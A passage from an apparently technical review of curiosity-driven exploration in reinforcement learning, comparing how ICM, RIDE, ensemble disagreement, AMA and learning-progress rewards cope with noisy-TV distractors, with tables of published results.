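Here d is the distance between the two feature vectors, and dₘ² is a running average of the squared distances to the nearest neighbours. K is 1 for identical vectors and about 0.001 for vectors a typical distance apart, so the sum works as a soft count of earlier visits. If the agent looks up ten neighbours and all are a typical distance away, the bonus is about 9.9. If one of them is an exact match because the agent has been here once before, the bonus falls to about 1.

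Noise in the features would defeat this scheme, because two visits to the same place would no longer match and the agent would collect close to the full bonus without going anywhere new. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues built the Random Disco Maze to provoke this failure. Each episode takes place in a new maze of 21 by 21 squares, which the agent sees from above. The agent moves one square at a time, and the episode ends if it steps into a wall. At every step, each piece of wall is randomly given one of five colours. Ten pieces of wall alone allow almost ten million colourings, so the agent practically never sees the same image twice. There is no task reward.

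With features trained on actions, the agent learned to explore the mazes thoroughly. It followed each branch as far as it could, then backtracked, often for a few dozen steps, to reach a part it had missed. With an untrained random encoder, the agent learned to stay away from the walls but did not explore. Moving back and forth between two squares produced new feature vectors at every step. An agent using random network distillation (RND), which rewards errors in predicting the output of a fixed random network, did no better than the agent with the random encoder.

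This is stronger evidence for the filter than the Doom experiment. The comparison between trained and untrained features used the same reward formula for both, so training on actions must explain the difference. The noise could also distract the agent from exploring, because it made a pointless action earn as much reward as exploring, whereas in Doom it added a similar amount to every action's reward.

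The evidence still comes from experiments that reward distance from stored features. The same noise left in the features may affect a forward model differently, because the nearest-neighbour bonus compares distances with their running average, while ICM uses the squared prediction error itself as the reward. The flickering walls are also easy to ignore, because their colours at one step are unrelated to those at the next and the agent's position stands out clearly against a black path.

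Some uncontrollable distractors are less artificial, such as the on-screen timer in the Atari game *Pitfall!*. The full Never Give Up agent multiplies its bonus by a factor based on RND, which responds to anything new in the image. A version with a single policy scored 15,200 on *Pitfall!* without this factor and 9,400 with it. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues suggest that the timer may be one reason for the lower score, because it is a false source of novelty. But the scores without the factor varied by ±9,400, so the difference may be due to chance.

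### Pictures and videos in the background

Most backgrounds have more structure than flickering walls. A passer-by on the left of the picture will still be near the left a moment later, and a network can learn such patterns. The main tests of inverse models with backgrounds like these come from offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed set of recordings and does no exploring. Researchers train an encoder on the recordings, then freeze it and train a policy on its features. The policy's score shows whether the features contain the information the task needs, not whether they would give a good curiosity reward.

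In *Principled Offline RL in the Presence of Rich Exogenous Information*, Islam, Tomar and colleagues (2022) used this procedure to compare a one-step inverse model, as in ICM, with ACRO, their multi-step version, which predicts the first action from two observations up to 15 steps apart. They first compared the two without distractors, on twelve sets of recordings of simulated bodies learning to run or walk. The one-step features averaged 288 points and ACRO 416. Because the one-step model scored about 30% lower even with nothing to filter, a low score with distractors doesn't by itself show that its features contain them.

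A second comparison suggests where the gap comes from. Islam and colleagues varied the skill of the policy that had made the recordings, and also trained an encoder to predict the action from the first observation alone, which amounts to imitating that policy:

| Recordings made by | One-step inverse model | ACRO | First observation only |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random policy | 94.7 | 82.9 | 0.5 |
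| A mix of mediocre policies | 241.0 | 228.8 | 229.4 |
| An expert policy | 187.5 | 525.8 | 496.8 |

The one-step model fell behind only on expert recordings, where plain imitation did almost as well as ACRO. An expert's next move is largely predictable from what it sees, and an encoder trained to predict that move will learn what the expert pays attention to. The one-step model can instead infer the move by comparing the body's pose before and after it, without learning what the expert pays attention to. A curious agent's own data will seldom look like an expert's, so this weakness may matter less for ICM.

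Islam and colleagues also ran experiments on Atari games with a different irrelevant photograph beside the screen in each episode. One of the other methods they tried, DRIML, learns to distinguish consecutive observations from random pairs. Reconstructions from a separate running task show that DRIML's features retain much of the background.

| Game | DRIML | One-step inverse model | ACRO |
|---|---|---|---|
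| Breakout | 1.0 | 3.8 | 20.6 |
| Pong | −20.0 | 8.6 | 11.8 |
| Qbert | 278 | 536 | 657 |
| Seaquest | 94 | 274 | 972 |

The one-step model beat DRIML in all four games, as expected if action prediction removes much of the photograph. It lost to ACRO in all four, by a wide margin in Breakout and Seaquest. However, a photograph that stays still for a whole episode barely distracts a curious agent, because the forward model can predict that it will look the same at the next step.

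Experiments with moving backgrounds are more relevant. When Islam and colleagues played a different video behind the simulated body in each episode, most methods' scores dropped, and ACRO outperformed all the others, including the one-step model.

Ortiz, Dedieu and colleagues (2024), in *DMC-VB*, found less benefit from one-step inverse models, which predict the action taken between consecutive observations. Each dataset in their benchmark contains a million recorded steps. In the hardest version, a video of falling objects plays behind the agent's body, the camera moves, and the body's colour varies. They compared several ways of pretraining an encoder with behavioural cloning, which trains the encoder and policy together to copy the recorded actions. Behavioural cloning performed best overall, and the one-step inverse model gave no advantage. Its encoder was frozen after pretraining, which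 put it at a disadvantage because it could not adapt as the policy trained. The result rules out the one-step inverse model as an easy fix for distracting backgrounds, but does not show whether its features contained too much information about the background or too little about the body.

Scores labeled "ICM" can be misleading on this question. In *Leveraging Separated World Model for Exploration in Visually Distracted Environments* (2024), Huang, Wan and colleagues had agents explore with videos of driving cars in the background, then trained them on walking tasks. Their own method averaged 0.82 of an expert's score. "ICM" averaged 0.69, which fell to 0.56 when the test used videos the agent had never seen. Huang and colleagues took their baselines from *Mastering the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark from Pixels* (2022), where the "ICM" features come from the encoder of Dreamer,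 an agent that learns a model of its world partly by reconstructing images. Training an encoder to reconstruct images encourages it to keep the background video. This version still uses the forward model's error as the reward, but it appears to lack the filter that Pathak and colleagues proposed, so its scores are probably not evidence that the filter fails.

### Learning without the true actions

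More recent work trains inverse models without action labels. Videos on the web show people and robots acting but do not record their actions, so researchers have tried to infer the actions from the images. In a method called LAPO, an inverse model takes two consecutive observations and outputs a vector, the latent action. A forward model then predicts the second observation from the first and the latent action. Both networks are trained to reduce the prediction error.

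The components are much the same as in ICM, but the inverse model no longer has a true action to match, so it does best by passing on whatever explains most of the change in the image. This is usually the body's movement when the background is still, but it may be the video when one is playing behind the body.

Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors*, tested this on four simulated bodies with 60 background videos, a shaking camera and changing body colours. They trained LAPO on 5,000 unlabelled trajectories per task, then used a few trajectories labelled with true actions to translate latent actions into real ones. LAPO did worse than an agent trained only to imitate the labelled trajectories.

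Nikulin and colleagues improved the latent actions without labels. They let the inverse model compare observations up to ten steps apart, stopped predicting pixels and enlarged the latent action from 128 numbers to 8,192. Quality rose eightfold, measured by how well a linear model could predict the true action from the latent one, but the resulting agents' performance at most doubled. The larger latent action helped because it could encode everything that changed in the picture, including the true action, so this part of the improvement came from no longer filtering out distractors.

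They also advise against forcing the latent action through a small codebook. The codebook in AC-State helps remove noise only because the encoder has to identify the true action. Without true actions, a small codebook may encode the background instead, if the background explains more of the change.

Nikulin and colleagues had true actions for about 2.5% of the data. Performance was 4.2 times higher on average when they used these actions to train the latent actions as well as for the translation afterwards, rather than for the translation alone. The average score reached 0.44, where 1 is the score of an agent that imitates the recordings with every action known.

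Even so, the partly labelled model did not filter out the background videos. Nikulin and colleagues trained decoders to reconstruct the observations from each model's features. The decoders could reproduce the videos from the features of the latent-action models, with or without the extra labels. They could not recover the background or the body's colour from the features of a multi-step inverse model trained only on true actions. The filtering thus depends on having the true action as the target, and combining an inverse model with a forward model is not enough to produce it.

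An ICM agent always has action labels, but it may have too few from the places where it needs them. Nikulin and colleagues found that, with few labelled trajectories, an inverse model predicted actions poorly in front of videos it had not seen in training, and did worse than their model trained on partly labelled data. A curious agent faces a similar problem whenever it enters a new room. Its encoder may have learned to ignore every screen it has seen so far and still respond to a new one, at least until the agent has trained in front of that screen.

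## Experiments with noise the agent can trigger

If the agent can switch the noise on, features trained to predict the agent's actions should retain the noise, and the agent should keep triggering it. Burda and colleagues tested this in 2018 by adding a television to their nine-room maze and giving the agent an action that changes the channel.

The agent starts in the room farthest from the goal and gets +1 for reaching it, on top of its curiosity reward. Each turn rotates its view by only 15 degrees, so looking around takes many steps. Adding the television drastically slowed learning for both agents with inverse-dynamics features and agents with random features, though some of them reached the goal consistently if the run was long enough.

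The inverse-dynamics features therefore gave no obvious protection against the noise. But Burda and colleagues did not test a television that changes channels by itself, so it is unclear how much of the slowdown came from letting the agent change the channel.

Burda and colleagues do not explain why some runs recovered. One likely reason is that the television stands in one place, so pressing the button changes the view only when the agent is facing the screen. An agent that wanders off may then find the goal by chance, and the reward for reaching it doesn't fade. To help the agent learn quickly from a rare reward, they also collected 512 steps at a time from each copy of the maze, instead of the usual 128, and trained on each batch eight times.

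### An agent that fires at walls

Savinov and colleagues saw similar behaviour without adding a television. They first checked their version of ICM in the Doom maze, where it reached a 100% success rate from all three sets of starting points. They then moved to DMLab, where the maze's layout and wall textures change in every episode. The agent had DMLab's usual nine actions, one of which fires the wall-marking gadget.

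In one test without a task reward, Savinov and colleagues scored each agent by how much of the floor it covered. ICM scored 72 and the plain agent 191. The plain agent had nothing to learn from and moved more or less at random, so curiosity made the agent explore less than random movement would have. ICM's coverage rose early in training and then fell. Videos show the trained ICM agent firing persistently, and in the tasks with sparse rewards it fired until it ran out of ammunition.

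Removing the fire action raised ICM's score only a little, to 87. The plain agent's score rose to 217, which widened the gap from 119 to 130, so firing cannot be the whole explanation. In the videos, the ICM agent without the fire action tended to get stuck near walls with varied textures. Savinov and colleagues suggest that the agent can change its view the most when it is close to a wall, which makes the next view harder to predict.

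The walls may be a milder version of the same trap. Nothing is random, but the textures are new in each episode, so a model without memory cannot predict what a turn will bring into view. The agent decides when to turn, and the way the texture shifts helps the inverse model identify the turn, so the features should keep information about the texture.

ICM did better when there was a goal to find. In these tasks, the agent has two minutes to reach the goal as often as it can, getting +10 and restarting from a random place each time. In the "Sparse" task, where the agent sometimes starts in the same room as the goal, ICM scored 23.8 and the plain agent 27.0. In the "Very Sparse" task, which rules out such starts, ICM scored 11.2 and the plain agent 8.6, so curiosity still helped somewhat when the goal was hard to find, despite the firing.

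### Both kinds of noise on one task

Savinov and colleagues also ran the most direct comparison of uncontrollable and action-triggered noise. They covered the lower right quarter of the agent's view with a television, which the agent could not turn away from, and tried three versions of it:

- **Uncontrollable noise.** The screen shows a new pattern of random pixels at every step.
- **Triggered noise.** The pattern changes only when the agent takes a special action.
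- **Triggered pictures.** The special action picks a random picture from a set of 3, 10 or 30 photographs of animals.

Besides the plain agent and ICM, they tested two versions of their own method, episodic curiosity, which rewards observations that seem many steps away from those already seen in the episode. The online version keeps training its sense of distance as the agent learns. The last agent, called Grid Oracle, is rewarded for each new patch of floor it visits, based on its true position. The scores below are averages over 30 runs, with standard deviations. In the Sparse task they were:

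| Television | Plain agent | ICM | Episodic curiosity | Episodic curiosity, online | Grid Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0 ± 5.1 | 23.8 ± 2.8 | 26.2 ± 1.9 | 41.6 ± 1.7 | 56.7 ± 1.3 |
| Uncontrollable noise | 11.6 ± 1.9 | 7.7 ± 1.1 | 18.7 ± 0.8 | 28.2 ± 2.4 | 38.8 ± 0.8 |
| Triggered noise | 9.8 ± 1.5 | 7.6 ± 1.1 | 14.8 ± 0.4 | 18.9 ± 1.9 | 39.3 ± 0.8 |
| 3 triggered pictures | 11.5 ± 2.1 | 10.0 ± 1.2 | 19.8 ± 0.7 | 24.3 ± 2.1 | 37.7 ± 0.7 |
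| 10 triggered pictures | 10.9 ± 1.8 | 10.5 ± 1.2 | 15.3 ± 0.4 | 26.6 ± 2.8 | 37.1 ± 0.7 |
| 30 triggered pictures | 8.5 ± 1.5 | 6.9 ± 1.0 | 13.1 ± 0.3 | 18.5 ± 0.6 | 37.4 ± 0.7 |

And in the Very Sparse task:

| Television | Plain agent | ICM | Episodic curiosity | Episodic curiosity, online | Grid Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.6 ± 4.3 | 11.2 ± 3.9 | 24.7 ± 2.2 | 40.5 ± 1.1 | 54.3 ± 1.2 |
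| Uncontrollable noise | 8.7 ± 1.9 | 6.0 ± 1.3 | 13.4 ± 0.6 | 26.0 ± 1.6 | 35.5 ± 0.6 |
| Triggered noise | 6.1 ± 1.8 | 5.7 ± 1.4 | 11.3 ± 0.4 | 12.5 ± 1.3 | 35.4 ± 0.8 |
| 3 triggered pictures | 6.5 ± 1.6 | 3.8 ± 0.8 | 13.8 ± 0.5 | 20.5 ± 1.3 | 35.4 ± 0.6 |
| 10 triggered pictures | 8.3 ± 1.8 | 4.7 ± 0.9 | 10.2 ± 0.8 | 17.8 ± 0.8 | 35.9 ± 0.6 |
| 30 triggered pictures | 6.3 ± 1.8 | 4.9 ± 0.7 | 7.4 ± 0.5 | 16.8 ± 1.4 | 36.3 ± 0.7 |

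ICM scored almost the same with uncontrollable noise as with triggered noise, getting 7.7 and 7.6 in the Sparse task and 6.0 and 5.7 in the Very Sparse task. If its features removed only uncontrollable noise, it should have done much better with that kind. The online version of episodic curiosity did show this difference, scoring 28.2 with uncontrollable noise and 18.9 with triggered noise in the Sparse task. Grid Oracle scored about the same with both, so one more useless action does little harm to an agent with a good reward.

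The number of pictures had no clear effect on ICM either. ICM's score fell with 30 pictures in the Sparse task, but so did the plain agent's, and in the Very Sparse task ICM did worst with three pictures. The effect may be too small to see. In the earlier example of a television with m pictures, the permanent error per press was 1 − 1/m, so three pictures give about 70% of the reward that thirty do.

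### Why uncontrollable noise hurt ICM

Much of the damage probably came through the policy network, whose input includes the television regardless of what the inverse-dynamics features contain. In the Sparse task, uncontrollable noise lowered ICM's score by 16.1 points, but it also lowered the plain agent's by 15.4 and Grid Oracle's by 17.9. The plain agent has no curiosity reward, and Grid Oracle's reward does not depend on the image, so noise in the reward cannot explain their losses. The television hides a quarter of the scene, and the policy network has to learn to ignore what appears there. A blank patch of the same size would have separated these two effects, but Savinov and colleagues did not try one.

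The Very Sparse task gives better evidence that the curiosity reward also went wrong. The plain agent scored about the same with and without uncontrollable noise, perhaps because it reached the goal less than once per episode anyway, but ICM fell from 11.2 to 6.0. If the noise had just made the maze harder to see, ICM should only have lost its advantage over the plain agent, but it scored 2.7 points lower.

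One explanation is that training left some of the noise in the features. But ICM could have fallen behind even if its features contained no noise. It had already explored less than the plain agent when curiosity was its only reward and there was no television. An agent that sees less of the maze finds the goal less often, which leaves curiosity as its main source of reward. Testing whether the television could be reconstructed from ICM's features would help decide between the two explanations.

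In the 2017 Doom experiment, ICM found the vest even with noise covering 40% of its view, a larger patch than the television in DMLab. But the Doom maze never changed, so the agent could learn a single route. In DMLab the agent has to find its way through a new maze each time, so losing part of the view is a greater handicap. Its encoder also has to distinguish the television from textures it has never seen.

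The settings differed too. Savinov and colleagues list a "forward inverse ratio" of 0.96 for ICM in DMLab and 0.2 in Doom, but do not define it. It is most likely β, the weight of the forward loss, because the Doom settings are then equivalent to those in the 2017 paper, which used a β of 0.2 and a policy weight of 0.1. Multiplying that paper's whole objective by 10 gives the policy a weight of 1 and the curiosity module a weight of 10, which is the "curiosity loss strength" that Savinov and colleagues list for Doom. If so, the forward loss had 24 times the weight of the inverse loss in DMLab and a quarter of its weight in Doom.

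This ratio of 0.96 does not explain how noise would get into ICM's features. If the forward loss trains the encoder, weighting it heavily should make the filter stricter against noise. If the ratio hurt ICM's results in that case, it more likely did so by making the features lose information about parts of the maze worth exploring, or by shrinking all of the features. If only the inverse loss trains the encoder, the ratio should have little effect on what the features contain.

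The weight of the curiosity reward may matter more. Savinov and colleagues tuned their DMLab settings on the Sparse task and chose a weight of 0.55, compared with 0.01 in Doom. If the heavy forward loss shrank the features, a larger weight would restore the reward to a useful size but also amplify any leftover noise.

### A car that freezes when the noise starts

The largest measured loss of exploration with inverse-dynamics features comes from MountainCar, a much simpler task in which a car has to rock back and forth in a valley to build up enough speed to climb out. The agent observes only the car's position and velocity, and controls the strength and direction of the car's push. In a paper presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, Hou and colleagues removed the usual rewards and placed three reward points at random locations. They then divided the possible combinations of position and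 velocity into 100 bins and counted how many bins the agent visited during training.

In the noisy version, the agent has a second control. Whenever it sets this control above zero, the car's true state freezes and the agent receives two random numbers between −1 and 1 instead of the car's position and velocity.

The comparison includes Hou and colleagues' own method, learning progress monitoring (LPM), which rewards improvement in the agent's predictions. The ensemble method rewards disagreement among several models, and the aleatoric mapping agent (AMA) of Mavor-Parker and colleagues subtracts the noise it expects. EDT and EME base their rewards on distances between observations, and RND is random network distillation. The averages over five runs were:

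| Method | Coverage without noise | Coverage with the noise control | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| LPM | 76.5% | 67.0% | 12.4% |
| Ensemble | 91.2% | 61.0% | 33.1% |
| EDT | 82.2% | 53.5% | 34.9% |
| RND | 45.5% | 28.0% | 38.5% |
| AMA | 33.0% | 13.2% | 60.0% |
| EME | 89.2% | 32.5% | 63.6% |
| Inverse-dynamics features | 90.9% | 12.8% | 85.9% |

Without noise, inverse-dynamics features came second by a fraction of a point, so the method can explore this task well. It also did well in a small grid world with lava and no added noise, where ICM and LPM performed about equally and beat the other methods. When the agent could trigger noise, inverse-dynamics features had the largest relative drop of the seven methods. Their final coverage was still about the same as that of AMA, which had much lower coverage without noise.

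An inverse model can easily recognise the noise. In the standard version of MountainCar, the velocity stays between −0.07 and 0.07, so a random number between −1 and 1 gives an impossible velocity 93% of the time. The forward model cannot predict the random numbers. It also cannot predict the true state when it returns, because the previous observation contained no information about the car. The forward model would therefore produce a large prediction error at every step if the agent alternated between noise and driving.

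But coverage depends on more than how strongly the noise attracts the agent. The car cannot reach new bins while it is frozen, so an agent that used the noise control on 95% of 100,000 steps would have only 5,000 steps to drive. The random observation also hides the car's position and velocity when the agent has to choose its next push. These two effects could lower coverage a good deal even if the agent had no preference for noise.

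The freeze can't explain the whole result, because LPM still covered 67% under the same rules. The agent with inverse-dynamics features must have triggered the noise more often, or driven worse in between. Counting how often each agent used the noise control would show which. Other useful additions would be a plain agent, which has no reason to seek noise but would sometimes trigger it by accident, and a version in which the car keeps rolling while the agent sees random numbers.

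### A maze with a noisy wall

Hou and colleagues tested both kinds of noise in a 3D maze with three rooms and 2,176 reachable states. The agents received only curiosity rewards. In one version, a wall in the middle room showed new random pixels at every step. In another, a random photograph replaced the agent's whole view whenever it did nothing.

According to the published account, which does not single out ICM, all the methods compared with LPM lost significant coverage when there was noise, particularly when the agent's actions triggered it. The greater loss from action-triggered noise is consistent with features trained on actions removing only uncontrollable noise, but it is weak evidence for the filter because methods without such features showed the same pattern.

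The two kinds of noise also differed in amount. The noisy wall affects the agent's view only when the agent faces it, whereas the photograph replaces the whole view, and the agent can trigger it anywhere in the maze. Action-triggered noise might therefore do more damage because there is more of it. The DMLab test avoids this problem because its television covers the same quarter of the view in both cases, and ICM scored about the same with either kind of noise.

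The maze also has a weaker form of the MountainCar problem. An agent that does nothing stays where it is, so it loses a step of exploration each time it triggers a photograph. Unlike the frozen car, it would have stayed still on that step even without the noise.

### Games that keep running

Mavor-Parker and colleagues added an action to Super Mario Bros and the Atari game Space Invaders that replaces the next frame with random grey photographs. When the agent chooses this action, the game still receives one of its ordinary actions and continues. The agents trained on curiosity alone, with five runs for each method.

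Curiosity based on inverse-dynamics features did better than curiosity based on pixels when there was no noise action, but with the action available, the agent using these features got stuck on the noise in both games. In Mario, Mavor-Parker and colleagues also tried random pixels instead of photographs, and every method except their own failed badly. The agent still wastes a move whenever it chooses noise, but a frozen game can't explain its failure.

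Mavor-Parker and colleagues also found a trap for curious agents that is part of the original Atari game Bank Heist. The player drives a car through mazes, robs banks and avoids the police. Each time the car leaves a maze through the side of the screen, the banks move to new random places. The player can also drop dynamite, and Mavor-Parker and colleagues say that the time of the explosion is impossible to predict.

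An agent with inverse-dynamics features first explored the maze, then settled into driving in and out of it while dropping dynamite. This happened without a television or an extra action. The agent kept moving but covered less and less new ground.

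## Changing the reward while keeping or replacing the features

The Bank Heist agent kept dropping dynamite because its reward included every prediction error, even those that no model could remove. Several researchers have since changed the reward formula. Some of the new rewards can use inverse-dynamics features, and others were introduced with different features.

The television with a remote control is a convenient test for all of them. In the earlier version, with ten pictures and one feature for each, ICM's reward averages 0.45 per press at η = 1 for as long as the agent keeps pressing. In a second version, every press shows a new noise pattern. Suppose each pattern gets a random feature vector of length 1, roughly at right angles to all the earlier ones. The forward model's best prediction is then all zeros, so its squared error is 1 and ICM's reward stays at 0.5 per press forever.

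### Paying for change

Raileanu and Rocktäschel (2020), in *RIDE*, kept ICM's three networks but did not use the forward model's error as the reward. They pay the agent for how far its action moves the features:

rⁱ = ‖φ(x′) − φ(x)‖ / √N(x′)

N(x′) is the number of times the agent has visited the new state in the current episode, including this visit. Without this division, the agent could collect reward by going back and forth between two states with very different features.

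On the ten-picture television, nine presses in ten change the picture, and each change moves the features by √2 ≈ 1.41, so the average reward starts near 1.27 per press. After 1,000 presses, each picture has appeared about 100 times, and the average reward has fallen to about 0.13. If the television shows endless fresh noise instead, and N counts whole observations, N stays at 1 and every press earns about 1.41 forever. The visit count therefore solves the problem for ten repeating pictures but not for fresh noise, and the features don't solve it in either case.

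Raileanu and Rocktäschel's own test resembles the ten-picture version. They used MiniGrid, a set of grid worlds with rooms and doors, and added a ball that changes to a random colour whenever the agent takes a certain action. The ball attracted the ICM agent and lowered its score, while RIDE still learned to reach the goal. But MiniGrid has only six colours, so the agent soon runs out of new ones. An agent rewarded only for rare states took longer to learn with the ball present, which suggests the counts registered each colour as a new state.

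RIDE's reward also varies more between actions than ICM's. In trained agents, the average RIDE reward was 0.049 for opening a door, 0.018 for moving forward and 0.007 for turning. The average ICM rewards for these actions were all between 0.005 and 0.006.

Both parts of the formula matter. In a task with twelve rooms, Raileanu and Rocktäschel found that an agent without the visit count saw at most ten different states per episode, compared with about 100 for the full method. An agent rewarded by the visit count alone solved none of the tasks.

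The drawback is that RIDE rewards change whether or not there is anything to learn from it. If the features still encoded a wall clock, the agent would keep earning reward from its movement even after the forward model had learned to predict it. Raileanu and Rocktäschel worried about a related problem, that the agent might seek out large changes that harm it. They tested this with moving obstacles that end the episode and deduct one point on contact. RIDE learned to avoid them, although the task reward directly penalized collisions.

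### Paying for disagreement

A second approach keeps the forward model but trains several copies of it. Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019), in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, trained five, each from different starting weights and on its own random resample of the data. The reward is the variance among their predictions:

rⁱ = average over the models of ‖fᵢ(x, a) − f̄(x, a)‖²

where f̄ is the average prediction. In a new place, the models have had little data and disagree. On a random outcome, they should all converge to the same average, so the reward should disappear even though each model's error stays high.

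The ten-picture television shows how quickly this could happen. If each model estimates how often each picture follows a press, the variance after n presses is about 0.72/n, which is 0.0072 after 100 presses and 0.00072 after 1,000.

With endless noise, the ideal result is nearly the same, at 0.8/n. But the models take the current picture as input, and that picture is always new. Unless all five have learned to ignore it, they will respond to it differently, and because variance is never negative, every disagreement adds to the reward.

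The method works with any features, but the 2019 experiments did not use inverse-dynamics features. Pathak and colleagues used random features for games and mazes, a digit classifier's features for handwritten digits, and, for a robot, features from a network trained on photographs.

In their simplest test, noisy MNIST, a picture of a handwritten 0 is always followed by another 0, while a 1 is followed by a random digit from 2 to 9. A good reward should end up equal for both. Disagreement fell almost to zero in both cases, whereas prediction error stayed higher for the 1s.

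They also returned to the maze with a television and a remote control. Disagreement did about as well as prediction error without the television and better with it. Both agents used random features, so the improvement came from the reward.

On a real robot arm, the disagreement agent touched unfamiliar objects in about 67% of its attempts, compared with 17% for random actions and 1% for an agent rewarded for prediction error. This comparison isolates the effect of the reward less well because the two agents were also trained differently. The disagreement reward does not depend on the next observation, so the researchers could train the policy by following the reward's gradient directly, while the prediction-error agent had to learn by trial and error.

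Ensembles also need many more parameters. *Variational Dynamic for Self-Supervised Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) lists 26.47 million for its disagreement ensemble, compared with 2.65 million for the forward model and 2.21 million for the inverse model in ICM. Jarrett and colleagues add that the models in an ensemble often converge too early to the same outputs, which would end the reward before the agent had finished exploring.

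### Subtracting the noise the agent expects

The aleatoric mapping agent (AMA) of Mavor-Parker and colleagues needs only one forward model, with two outputs. One output is the predicted mean μ̂ of the next observation, and the other is a predicted variance σ̂² for each of its entries. The reward is the squared error minus the error that the model expected:

rⁱ = ‖x′ − μ̂‖² − k Σσ̂²

The sum runs over all the entries, and k sets how much of the expected error to subtract. The model trains on the loss

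Σ[(x′ − μ̂)² / σ̂² + b ln σ̂²]

A larger predicted variance makes the first term smaller, and the logarithm stops the variance from growing without limit. For a fixed mean, the loss is lowest when σ̂² equals the average squared error divided by b. A well-trained AMA therefore receives an average reward of (1 − k/b) times the irreducible error, which is zero when k = b = 1.

After a press on the ten-picture television, the squared error and the total predicted variance are both always 0.9, so the reward is exactly 0. With endless noise, both are 1 and the reward is again 0, as long as the network predicts the right variance for pictures it has never seen. Mavor-Parker and colleagues warn that variance estimates may be unreliable for unfamiliar data.

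Another weakness is that the loss fits the predicted variance to whatever error the model currently makes, including error that more training would remove. This helps when the model is too weak to predict something, because the agent will stop seeking it out. But it can also turn the agent away from something it could learn slowly.

The values of k and b matter a great deal in practice. Mavor-Parker and colleagues varied them in MiniGrid, where they counted newly visited states, and in Super Mario Bros, where they measured the greatest distance covered. The third column gives the share of the irreducible error that should remain in the reward:

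| k | b | 1 − k/b | MiniGrid, no TV | MiniGrid, TV | Mario, no TV | Mario, TV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −4 | 100 | 70 | – | – |
| 1 | 0.1 | −9 | 100 | 92 | – | – |
| 2 | 0.1 | −19 | 115 | 107 | 598 | 641 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | – | – | 568 | 516 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 85 | 5 | 725 | 814 |
| 2 | 1 | −1 | – | – | 616 | 715 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.9 | 44 | 3 | – | – |
| 2 | 10 | 0.8 | – | – | 1,092 | 451 |

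Every setting that should leave some noise in the reward performed worse when the television was present. More surprisingly, so did k = b = 1 in MiniGrid, where the noise should have cancelled but the agent found only 5 new states instead of 85. One likely reason is that Mavor-Parker and colleagues clipped the MiniGrid rewards to between 0 and 1. If the error is sometimes above its expected value and sometimes below it, clipping removes the negative rewards and keeps the positive ones, so noise is rewarded again. They also report that the network tended not to predict uncertainty on MiniGrid's sparse observations. Their main MiniGrid experiments used k = 1 and b = 0.1, which pushes the reward for noise far enough below zero that clipping sets it to zero.

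### When ensembles and random networks are trapped

With those settings, AMA explored MiniGrid almost as well with the television as without it. The television filled about half of the next observation with random values whenever the agent chose an otherwise useless action. Ensemble disagreement also explored well despite the television, but random network distillation (RND) did not.

RND is vulnerable to endless noise, although researchers had often assumed that it was safe from noise because it has no forward model. Its target, the output of a fixed random network, is always the same for the same picture, so the error soon disappears on the ten-picture television. But endless noise gives the network a new picture to learn after every press.

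In Mario and Space Invaders with the added noise action, the random photographs trapped both the RND and ensemble agents. AMA, which predicted pixels with k = 2 and b = 1, did much better than either. Mavor-Parker and colleagues suggest that the ensemble's estimate of epistemic uncertainty becomes unreliable when the trap contains many new states. The ensemble did considerably worse when random pixels replaced the photographs, which fits this explanation.

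Other experiments confirm the problem with RND. Jarrett and colleagues found that it performed much worse in a small maze when an idle action covered the view with noise. Bhaskara and Wang found that an RND agent got stuck at a television when RND received the television's pixels, but not when it received only the agent's state. Even then, the agent spent only 52.8% of its time in the predictable part of the world late in training, because RND rewards states that are new to the agent, whether or not they are learnable.

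### Paying for progress

Learning progress monitoring (LPM), the method of Hou and colleagues, returns to Schmidhuber's remedy of 1991 and rewards improvement in the model. It works in cycles:

1. The forward model predicts each next observation, and the agent records the logarithm of the mean squared error, ε.
2. At regular intervals, the forward model trains on the stored transitions.
3. A second network, the error model g, trains on the recorded errors, which come from the forward model as it was before this update. It learns what error the old model would be expected to make for a given observation and action.
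4. The reward is the old model's expected error minus the new model's actual error:

rⁱ = g(x, a) − ε

There is no reward until the agent has recorded enough errors, 100 of them in the MNIST test.

On the ten-picture television, an untrained model that predicts all zeros has a squared error of 1. Learning to predict one tenth for each picture lowers the error to 0.9, which gives a reward of ln(1/0.9) ≈ 0.11. After that, the old and new errors are equal, so a press gives no reward. Endless noise also gives no reward on average, because the model can't get better at predicting it. The error model's estimate for an unfamiliar picture may be too high or too low, so its mistakes can cancel out, whereas every disagreement in an ensemble adds to the reward.

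An error model also avoids a problem with simpler measures of progress. If the agent compared only one error before an update with one after, chance could make the second larger even though the model had improved. Hou and colleagues prove that such a reward can be negative while the model is gaining information. Bhaskara and Wang observed a similar problem in practice, where a progress reward based on single errors encouraged the agent to visit noisy places, and the agent could do worse than one that moved at random.

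Hou and colleagues also prove that LPM's reward is at least proportional to the information gained about the model, and zero when no information is gained. The proof assumes Gaussian noise with the same spread everywhere. A television that is random only after a press breaks that assumption, so evidence for LPM in this case has to come from experiments.

On noisy MNIST, LPM's rewards for predictable and random transitions both reached zero after about 150 training steps. AMA's rewards took about 400 steps and differed between the two kinds of transition along the way. In the 3D maze with 2,176 reachable states, LPM covered 1,434 states with the noisy wall and 1,340 when the agent could trigger photographs.

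Hou and colleagues then tested LPM on several Atari games, this time with the games' own rewards. They added two idle actions that replaced the observation with a random photograph. LPM did best in four of six comparisons, some with this noise and some without. The noise lowered its score by 3.9% in Space Invaders and 4.7% in Up'n Down, and raised it by 0.3% in Ms. Pac-Man. EME, one of the distance-based methods, led in Space Invaders without noise but scored zero with it. In a separate test on Montezuma's Revenge, a game that rarely gives points, LPM began to score within 20 million steps, while RND needed 50 million.

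LPM has drawbacks even without noise. In MountainCar, it explored less than inverse-dynamics features until the noise control was added. It also gives the agent no incentive to return to something learnable while the model is failing to improve on it. Because the reward uses a logarithm, cutting an error from 0.002 to 0.001 gives the same reward as cutting it from 2 to 1, so tiny improvements in familiar places can compete with large ones elsewhere.

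### Explaining the outcome afterwards

Jarrett and colleagues turned their example of the hidden dice roll into an algorithm. After each step, a network called the generator looks at x, a and x′ and produces a vector z, which should contain whatever was unpredictable about the outcome. A second network, the reconstructor f, then tries to reproduce x′ from x, a and z. The reward has two terms:

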